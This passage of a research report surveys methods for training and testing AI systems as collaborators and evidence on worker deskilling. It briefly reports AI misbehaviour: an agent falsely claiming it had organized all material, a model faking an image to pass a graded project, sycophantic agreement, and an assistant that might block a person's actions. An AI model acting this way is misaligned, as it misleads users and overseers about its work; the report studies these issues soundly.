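| Math: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5 percent over the better of the two alternatives, a relative gain that amounts to about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more than document quality did. Because training rewarded interactivity directly, the model may partly have learned to look collaborative.

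A study also tested CollabLLM with real people. The 201 participants, recruited online, each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time. About 57 percent of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 percent for the original model. One participant said CollabLLM was good at "making you think of things you never thought of". This is better evidence than most such methods have, but only the writers judged their documents. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether an assistant could have finished in fewer.

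Telling a model to ask questions worked less well than training it to. People spent more time with an assistant instructed to ask questions than with CollabLLM, which was trained to, and one complained that the instructed assistant asked "the same questions over and over". But CollabLLM also asks too much. On a test that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model, and on about 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with about 10 percent. Wu and colleagues count this as a success overall, but a user whose questions are mostly clear would probably find it irritating.

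### Giving credit to the right reply

A conversation's final score doesn't show which replies helped. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ITPO, a method that divides the score among the replies. ITPO copies the model being trained and adjusts the copy until it assigns more probability to the text of successful conversations, and less to the text of failed ones, than an unchanged copy does. For each reply, it adds up the differences in log probability between the two copies to get that reply's credit.

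The version that usually worked best then gives reply *k* this share of the final score:

share of reply *k* = exp(*c*ₖ/η) / sum of exp(*c*/η) over all replies

The number η controls how evenly the method spreads the score. A very small η gives almost all of it to the best reply, and a very large η splits it equally among all replies. For example, suppose a conversation has three replies with *c*/η values of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are then 67, 24 and 9 percent, so a final score of 0.8 gives them 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A useful early question can receive most of the reward even though the answer comes later.

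Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on a small model with simulated users. With one standard training algorithm, the model solved 29.1 percent of math problems when every reply received the full final score and 32.5 percent when ITPO divided that score among the replies. Scores for document writing rose from 37.4 to 44.8, and scores for medical diagnosis rose from 65.1 to 69.2.

The credits also mostly matched human judgment. Three human experts picked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations, and ITPO's credits matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, so a strong model is better at judging single replies. Wang and colleagues argue that using such a model to judge every reply would make training too slow and expensive.

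### Predicting what the user will say

Wu's method scores a reply by simulating the user's reaction during training. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) go further and train the assistant to predict that reaction. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean understanding what others know and want.

At each turn, the assistant asks a question, writes a draft or submits the last draft it showed. Before showing a new draft, it predicts how the user would reply, and if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft, up to three times. During training, the simulated user's actual reply shows the assistant how accurate its prediction was. The simulator also comments afterwards on the drafts that the assistant discarded, so that the assistant can learn from those too.

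The method reached 79.6 percent accuracy on collaborative math problems, compared with 74.1 percent for a model with the same reward but only an ordinary prompt. Its gain on programming, from 48.9 to 51.1, was smaller than the margin of error. Part of the math gain came from the method's instructions to draft and revise, since a model with those instructions but no training in prediction reached 77.8 percent. Adding the prediction training raised the score in all six of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, and it reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8 percent on programming and 17 percent on writing.

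The math result also depends on an unusually well-informed simulated user. The simulator has the solution and comments on the assistant's errors without revealing the answer, and the conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer. A real user who needs help with a competition problem usually can't tell that an answer is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that how often an assistant asks questions is a poor measure of how well it collaborates. By the end of training, the assistant never asked questions about math and rarely asked about programming, where the request already contained most of what it needed. It asked questions in about a third of its moves on writing, where the user had left more unsaid. When the researchers added a bonus for varying its moves, it kept asking questions on all three tasks and scored lower on each.

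By contrast, the comparison model submitted its first attempt on programming and writing tasks and never used the feedback, even though its reward covered the whole conversation. A better reward isn't always enough, because a model that never tries a second draft can't learn the value of revising.

CollabLLM and Collaborative Theory of Mind lower the model's score for whatever the user has to read or write. This suits someone who wants a document finished quickly, but it treats the user as a source of information to consult as little as possible. The scoring doesn't reward leaving the user work they do well or want to keep. A model that could predict every correction would score highest by never consulting the user. These methods can make an AI better at doing what a person wants, but they may still lead to automation.

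### Work that a weaker partner can continue

A model can also learn to leave its work in a state that someone else can take over. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs the model in training, the "senior", with a weaker "junior" that doesn't change. The two write a solution together, and a coin toss decides which of them writes each word. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, so the senior does better if it writes things that the junior can continue without making a mistake.

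This avoids having to define clear writing in advance. A strong model asked to prove that the first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 might begin with a generating function, an advanced tool that would confuse many readers. A proof by induction, which shows that each case follows from the one before, is easier to take over. The senior doesn't need a rule for choosing between them, because solutions that confuse the junior tend to fail.

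West and colleagues tested this on grade-school math problems with versions of Llama 2, an old and fairly weak model. In earlier training, the senior had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which the junior didn't do. The share of the senior's answers with this notation fell from 99 percent to 0 within 20 rounds of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the junior left it at 99 percent.

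The senior's accuracy fell from 39 to 33 percent, still well above the junior's 24 percent. The partner may not have caused this loss, since the same simple training method without a partner lowered accuracy from 40 to 34 percent. Later refinements to the method avoided most of the loss.

No people took part, and the brackets wouldn't have confused anyone who can do the arithmetic. Swapping writers between words is also very different from a lawyer taking over a half-finished contract review. But tandem training is the only one of these methods that directly rewards a model for keeping its partner able to do the work, and a person who has to step in when an agent fails needs that ability. To test whether the method helps people, researchers could have them finish solutions started by models trained with and without a junior partner.

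### When the AI doesn't know the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a different idea, the assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. With θ standing for the goal that the AI can't see, both try to maximize:

E[sum over time of γ^(*t*−1) × *R*(situation, person's action, AI's action; θ)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To do well, the AI has to work out θ from what the person does. Because its reward depends on the real goal rather than the person's approval, it has a reason to ask or wait when unsure and nothing to gain by fooling the person.

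The researchers tried this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where the person sees a plan of a house and the AI doesn't. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. A correct action, such as placing the right block, earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the AI takes it. If the AI assigns probability *p* to a block being right, placing it earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average. Leaving aside what it could learn by waiting, the AI should act only if *p* is above one half.

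A standard training algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the AI's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the AI only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the AI might stop the person from placing any blocks.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next. A planner then uses these predictions to search for good actions, much as a chess program does. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house, and the person needed 179 actions instead of 245. It could dig out a foundation after watching the person mark the outline. When it built walls too high and the person removed a block, it removed the other extra blocks.

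Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone.

In an assistance game, the person has a role only while they know something the AI doesn't. The reward is the same whoever places a block, so an AI that had worked out the whole plan could finish the house alone. An assistance game would therefore offer workers little protection in jobs where the goal is easy to state, and more in jobs where people discover what they want as they work, as the researchers who used Cocoa often did.

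### Simulated people and real ones

Most of these methods depend on a simulated person, and an assistant that works well with the simulation may not work well with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues, unusually, measured how simulated people differed from real ones. They recorded five people building houses, then compared several kinds of simulated builder with them.

| Builder working alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
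|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |
| Simulator trained only to score points | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulator that imitates recorded people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Simulator that imitates people and plans ahead | 26% | 75% | 91% |

The simulator designed only to score points was far too good compared with real people, and the one designed only to imitate them was too slow, probably because its small errors built up. A simulator that combined the two approaches came close to people's real pace. Assistants trained with such simulators generally did best when paired with other simulated builders.

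Conversation is harder to check because so many replies are reasonable. Collaborative Theory of Mind uses rules to decide whether a predicted reply sounds satisfied, and those rules come from phrases in tens of thousands of its simulator's own messages. A real user might be politely vague about a bad draft or close the window. Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step. CollabLLM's human study is more encouraging because its training with a simulator carried over to real writers.

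### What developers tell their models

Companies also write down how they want their models to treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, says that Claude should not encourage people to depend on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. But if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it would be bad for them, Claude should take that into account.

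The constitution tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can say so but should still try the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should mention them but doesn't have to fix them. It should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

These rules work well for people who know what they want. They are less helpful to a programmer who hands over a little more work each month without noticing that a skill is slipping, because no single request reveals the problem. Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict its default behavior, so an employer could probably have it supply finished code without explanations.

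OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The company justifies its approach by appealing to human autonomy. It wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority, rather than decide for themselves what is good for society. Users can change defaults such as the depth and format of an answer, so someone who wants to learn can ask for an explanation before the solution.

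Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution's text to create training data and rank replies. Claude itself produces some of that data from the constitution, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, but it also trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models don't yet follow it fully. Training can lag behind changes to the text, teach something that conflicts with it, or produce the right behavior for reasons that fail in new situations. OpenAI leaves the exact training method out of the Spec, so outsiders can't tell how much training rewards a reply for helping someone learn compared with solving the problem.

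That balance matters for flattery, which both companies want their models to avoid. A participant in Wu's study complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Rewarding whole conversations doesn't automatically fix this, because if part of the score depends on how engaged or satisfied the user seems, the model can easily raise it by agreeing. CollabLLM limits the problem by also scoring the finished task. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest basing a coding assistant's reward on tests that the user never sees, so that pleasing the user with a faulty program wouldn't increase the reward.

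Not all work comes with such tests. Anthropic also grades real conversations for signs that Claude is weakening people's own judgment. Its scale for distorted beliefs runs from giving accurate information, through flattering users and agreeing with doubtful beliefs, to confirming delusions. Anthropic treats dependence as a factor that can make such harm worse, and distinguishes a person who asks whether to send a message now from one who delegates every decision. This grading can reveal flattery that a satisfied user would not report.

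### When the person learns nothing

In one task, which Wang and colleagues call "math tutoring", a simulated student reveals a problem bit by bit, and the AI has to draw out the missing details. The reward depends on whether the AI's answer is correct, minus a small penalty for length. The AI can therefore get full marks without teaching the student anything, and a long explanation lowers its score.

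The other methods also score the result and don't measure what the person can do afterwards. In an invented example, two AI assistants each help an apprentice mechanic diagnose faults, and both pairs are right 90 percent of the time. Each apprentice could diagnose 40 percent of faults alone at the start. After a month, one can diagnose 70 percent alone and the other still only 40 percent. A reward for joint results would score the two assistants equally, and a penalty for length would favor whichever explained less.

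A developer who wanted to reward learning could add a term for it:

reward = joint result + *k* × (solo score afterwards − solo score before)

If *k* is 0.5, the first assistant earns 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 1.05, and the second earns 0.90. The solo scores are hard to get. Today's user simulators can't supply them, because a language model playing an apprentice may already know the answer and doesn't learn or forget as a person does. The developer would have to test real people without the AI, perhaps weeks later, and training would have to wait for the results.

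## Testing the person and the AI together

Real people are too slow to take part in most training, but developers can still include them in the tests they use to choose which version of a model to keep. In most popular tests, the AI works alone on a task and receives a score. A team choosing among several versions usually keeps the one that scores highest, then does more of whatever raised the score. A version that asks better questions, or explains its work so that a person can spot a mistake, earns no credit for that in these tests.

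Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing AI alone pushes it toward replacing people. They point out that researchers conventionally call a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a person at it. Andreas Haupt, quoted in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, is blunter: "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong this push is, and companies might well want autonomous agents regardless of what the tests rewarded. But a team will struggle to improve how well people and AI work together if it never measures it.

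### Two solo tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main tests of AI on economically valuable work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, created its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

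The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which rates models against one another, and its scores can't be converted into these percentages. Claude Opus 4.8 led that ranking in June 2026 with 1,890 points.

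The other test, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects took a median of 11.5 hours of human work and had a median price of $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

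These are large gains on real work, but both tests leave out the parts of a job that involve other people. GDPval gives the AI everything it needs at the start and allows one attempt. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

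Attempts to raise the score can also automate more of the work around a task. The Center for AI Safety got better results by adding a second AI that criticizes each piece of work as a demanding client would, then having the first AI revise it. This is a sensible way to improve an agent that has to work alone, but a team building a tool for freelancers might instead have worked on getting useful criticism from the freelancer.

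In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings if an expert tries the model, reviews its work and takes over when it isn't good enough. They find that this could save time and money, but they calculated this from separate measurements. A real expert might accept bad work or spend an hour repairing something that would have been quicker to redo.

### The more accurate model can be the worse partner

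An invented example shows how testing the AI alone can pick the wrong model. Model A is right 90 percent of the time, and its users catch 20 percent of its errors. Model B is right 85 percent of the time, but its users catch 60 percent of its errors, perhaps because it shows its evidence more clearly. If users correct every error they catch and never overturn a correct answer, the team's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that users catch. The team is therefore right 92 percent of the time with Model A and 94 percent with Model B.

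| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 85% |
| Errors that users catch and correct | 20% of 10% = 2% | 60% of 15% = 9% |
| Person and AI together | 92% | 94% |

Model A scores five points higher than the other model when tested alone, but two points lower when each is tested working with a person. Model A's users would have to catch 40 percent of its errors for the team scores to be equal.

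The idea comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who asked in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) whether developers should give up a little accuracy to get a more predictable AI. If an AI's mistakes are all on handwritten invoices, a clerk can learn to check those and trust the rest, but if they are scattered at random, the clerk has to check every invoice or risk missing some mistakes.

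Model B's lead depends heavily on the assumption that users never overturn correct answers. People who catch more errors may just be more suspicious of all answers. If model B's users also changed 2.4 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, its lead would disappear. A team test therefore has to count both the errors people fix and the errors they introduce.

The AI can also turn a person's correct answer into a wrong one. Noorani and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious when to count this in a conversation. A doctor might name the right diagnosis in the first message and drop it after the AI's reply. Scoring only the doctor's final list would record this as an ordinary human miss, while counting every diagnosis the doctor named could attribute the omission to the AI.

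### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Each test has to specify the participants and their training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect such tests to be harder and more realistic than existing ones, and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly.

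They treat the team as an economist would treat a factory, with computing power as the capital and human time as the labor:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the amount of computing the AI may use, and *L* is the minutes the person spends. Each model has its own *f*. Setting *L* to zero gives the AI's solo score, and setting *K* to zero gives the person's. The tester can also report how much each extra minute of human time adds to *Y*.

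Suppose one model scores 80 alone, 84 with 10 minutes of a person's time and 86 with 20 minutes, while another scores 70, 86 and 90 under the same conditions. The second model is better for anyone who can spare 10 minutes, despite its lower solo score. A buyer whose staff will work with the model all day couldn't learn this from a leaderboard that reports only solo scores.

However, a centaur evaluation may show that extra human time adds nothing, and an employer may use that result to justify full automation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to score the team's output and also measure whether people learn, rely on the AI when they should, and feel in control.

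### Are team tests practical?

Testers can run a solo benchmark overnight, but a team test needs ethics approval, recruitment, training and pay. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using solo tests for screening, simulated partners for quick design changes, and real people only for systems close to release or for setting a baseline in a new field. They want to keep solo tests because some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to be safe when nobody is helping them.

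The cost objection is weaker for tests of real work, because those need people to grade them anyway. Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour to grade. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI. The AI passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25 percent. In one of the center's examples, the model had faked a bathroom picture with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

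Variation between people is a more serious problem. Suppose people's scores typically differ from the average by 15 points (one standard deviation), and a tester wants to detect the two-point difference between models A and B. With a separate group for each model, the tester would need about 880 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If everyone instead used both models in random order, and the difference between each person's two scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 50 people would be enough. This design works only if using one model doesn't change how people work with the next.

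A six-month trial could also end with precise results for a model that is no longer sold, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year. Companies can get results sooner by comparing versions in products people already use, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project suggests. Some findings should apply to later models, such as whether people notice errors more often when the evidence appears next to each claim. But a team's score with one model may not carry over to the next. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

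### What team tests have found

Yijia Shao, who led the survey of which tasks workers want to hand over, has also built a system for testing a person and an agent as a team. In a June 2026 talk published as Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* (2026), Shao describes a person and an agent working in the same space on travel plans, literature reviews or data tables. Either can act, message the other or wait at any time. If each is waiting for the other, the system prompts the agent to act.

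Shao's team compared agents that worked with people against agents that worked alone. With real users, the best collaborative agents beat the solo agents in 86 percent of comparisons on travel planning, 74 percent on data tables and 66 percent on literature reviews. The collaborative agents also made mistakes that a solo test would miss. One falsely told its user that it had organized all the material.

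These win rates show that the AI did better with a person involved, but they don't show that people did better than they would have alone. Shao acknowledges that the gains could come from people doing much of the work. People also differed far more from each other than coding agents did, so Shao wants as much effort to go into training people as into building better agents.

A later comparison gives stronger evidence for testing the person and the AI together, because it found a difference that testing the agent alone couldn't have detected. Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork use the same model and underlying agent software, but members of the public did significantly better with Cowork. Shao attributes this mainly to the interface, since Cowork doesn't require typing commands into a terminal and shows a checklist of what it has done.

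Simulated users would make such tests cheaper, and Shao found that agents made similar kinds of errors with simulated and real people. But some simulated sessions never finished, because each side expected the other to act. More than 150 real people took part, and all of their sessions finished. They kept the work going even when the agent behaved badly. Real people are also harder to satisfy than simulated ones, so tests with simulated users can underestimate how often an agent finishes the work and overestimate how satisfied people will be with it.

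*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) requires the simulated user to help solve the problem. In its telecom test, an AI agent can look up a customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to explain to the customer what to do and find out what happened. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of these problems, about 18 percentage points fewer than when it controlled the phone itself. GPT-5 later reached 97 percent, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

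A high score on *τ²-Bench* is good evidence that a model can give clear instructions, but it is little evidence about complementarity, because the customer carries out the instructions without contributing any expertise. The uncertified worker wearing the Aviation Maintenance Automator has much the same role.

A team test can also show that an AI tool adds nothing. The economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues had teams check whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams led by AI succeeded 37 percent of the time, far less often than people with or without AI help. But AI help gave people no measurable advantage, and teams with it caught fewer major errors than teams without it. Newer models would probably do better alone, but only another team test could show whether people using them would catch more errors.

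### METR's trials with programmers

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had, on average, about five years' experience on their projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

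| Effect of AI on time per task | Change |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The evidence is stronger that the programmers misjudged the tool's effect. A company that had only surveyed them would have concluded that the tool was saving them time.

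The trial used old models and people who already knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about programmers today. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

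METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a trial that made them do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join said they had left some tasks out for the same reason, and those are likely to be the tasks on which AI helps most.

Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the programmer leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it includes one task with a 50 percent saving and five with none, an average of about 8 percent. Random assignment can't fix this, because it applies only to the tasks the programmer submits.

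Agents have also made time harder to measure. Researchers have to decide whether to count the programmer's own time or the time from start to finish, and a programmer running several agents at once may not know how to divide the time between them.

### A test plan

A company choosing a tool for its own staff can use methods from these studies. Kulveit and colleagues propose a first test in which people alone, AI alone, and people with AI work on real programming problems. They would also test people without AI before and after they work with it. The plan below adds a delay before the last test, since a skill may take weeks to fade.

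| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Shows whether the tool helps at all |
| AI alone | Shows whether the person still improves the result |
| Person and AI together | Measures the arrangement the company would actually use |
| Person alone again, some months later | Shows whether the person has gained or lost skill |

The tester should randomly assign tasks to the first three conditions from a list made before anyone knows which tasks will allow AI. The team should use the real product under normal deadlines, because people who know they have plenty of time will check more carefully than they do at work. The tester should record accuracy, how many minutes people spend, how often they fix the AI's errors, and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones.

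Suppose contract reviewers find 70 percent of problems alone, the AI finds 82 percent, and together they find 88 percent. The reviewers and the AI are complementary, so the company has a reason to keep the reviewers. Three months later, the reviewers find only 62 percent alone. To tell whether the tool caused the decline, the company needs to compare them with similar reviewers who worked without it for the same three months. If that second group still finds 70 percent, the tool has probably lowered the share of problems its users can find alone by 8 percentage points, even though the team's score is high.

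When a new model is released, the company can rerun the AI-alone condition on the same tasks in about a day. If the new model makes different errors from the old one, the team result is out of date, even if the AI-alone score has gone up.

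## Keeping workers' skills

A team's score can rise while its members get worse at doing the job on their own, as happened to the contract reviewers in the invented trial. Researchers call this deskilling, a term that covers both experienced workers losing skills they no longer use and beginners failing to learn them because the machine does the work that would have taught them. A tool can also help people learn faster than they would without it.

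Workers' results with the tool can't show which of these is happening. In another invented example, three insurance adjusters each catch 90 percent of fraudulent claims with help from the same AI.

| Adjuster | Alone at the start | With the AI | Alone after six months with the AI | Alone after six months without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran who loses skill | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Beginner who learns too little | 40% | 90% | 45% | 60% |
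| Beginner who learns faster | 40% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The three adjusters look equally good to their manager. Testing them without AI would reveal the veteran's decline. To tell that the beginner learned too little, the manager would again need a comparison group without AI, because going from 40 to 45 percent looks like progress.

*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that had supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 percent on a take-home midterm and 49 percent on a supervised, in-person final. The exams were different and many students dropped the class, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI had helped, but nobody could have predicted the final average from the midterm average.

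### Beginners who never gain the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers through a research program at Anthropic. The programmers had to complete two small tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

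Half of the participants could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz on the Python library Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

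The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, while people with AI ran into one. Some of those errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them probably taught people what the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups.

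| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
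| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the top three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. But they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have been more curious or learned faster to begin with. A row with only two people is also too small to support conclusions. Typing out the AI's code by hand didn't lead to noticeably better scores than pasting it, which suggests that extra work helps only if it makes people think about the code.

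The trial is good evidence that an assistant can reduce what people learn in an hour. It doesn't show whether they would catch up over months in a real job, where they would have more reason to learn the library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents leave the user even less to do, but they didn't test one.

The researchers also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. A company that wants to know what its staff can do without AI will have to supervise the test.

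In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested whether a different design could protect learning among nearly 1,000 high school students practicing math in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups. One practiced with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

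During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base students did 17 percent worse than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't carry over to unaided work. PsyPost reports that students copied GPT Base's wrong answers without understanding them. It also reports that they misjudged how much they had learned, so asking users whether a tool is teaching them is a poor test.

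Sometimes workers who use AI neither gain nor lose skills of their own. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did better on data science tasks with AI. Wiles and colleagues, whose work Shen and Tamkin cite, compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access. That is a problem if the firm wanted to train data scientists, but not if it only wanted consultants who could analyze some data and is willing to keep paying for the tool.

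Beginners may also lose confidence. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), especially junior ones, seemed afraid to do parts of their job without AI or felt unable to. Interviews can't show whether they had lost the ability, but a recruiter who is afraid to assess an applicant without AI will probably get less practice at it.

### Experts who lose it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

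Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

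Something other than AI could still have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the patients seen before and after the centers adopted AI differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The drop remained after the analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but the analysis couldn't account for everything else that might have changed at the centers in those months. A comparison with centers that hadn't yet adopted AI would have helped.

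The other measurements are less worrying. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. If they had only become less careful, a reminder might be enough, but doctors who had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and guessed that overreliance on the AI was part of the cause.

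Other studies haven't confirmed the decline. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found doctors became neither better nor worse. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of Okumura and colleagues reassuring. The Polish study gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

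### Workers who learn faster

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who got an AI assistant at different times. They resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

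The AI assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, which let the economists see how workers performed without it. During these outages, workers still resolved problems faster than they had before they used the AI. Those who followed its suggestions more closely also gained more. Beginners improve with time anyway, but workers received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The outages are good evidence that some of the improvement came from learning, though they can't show how well people would do after a year without the tool.

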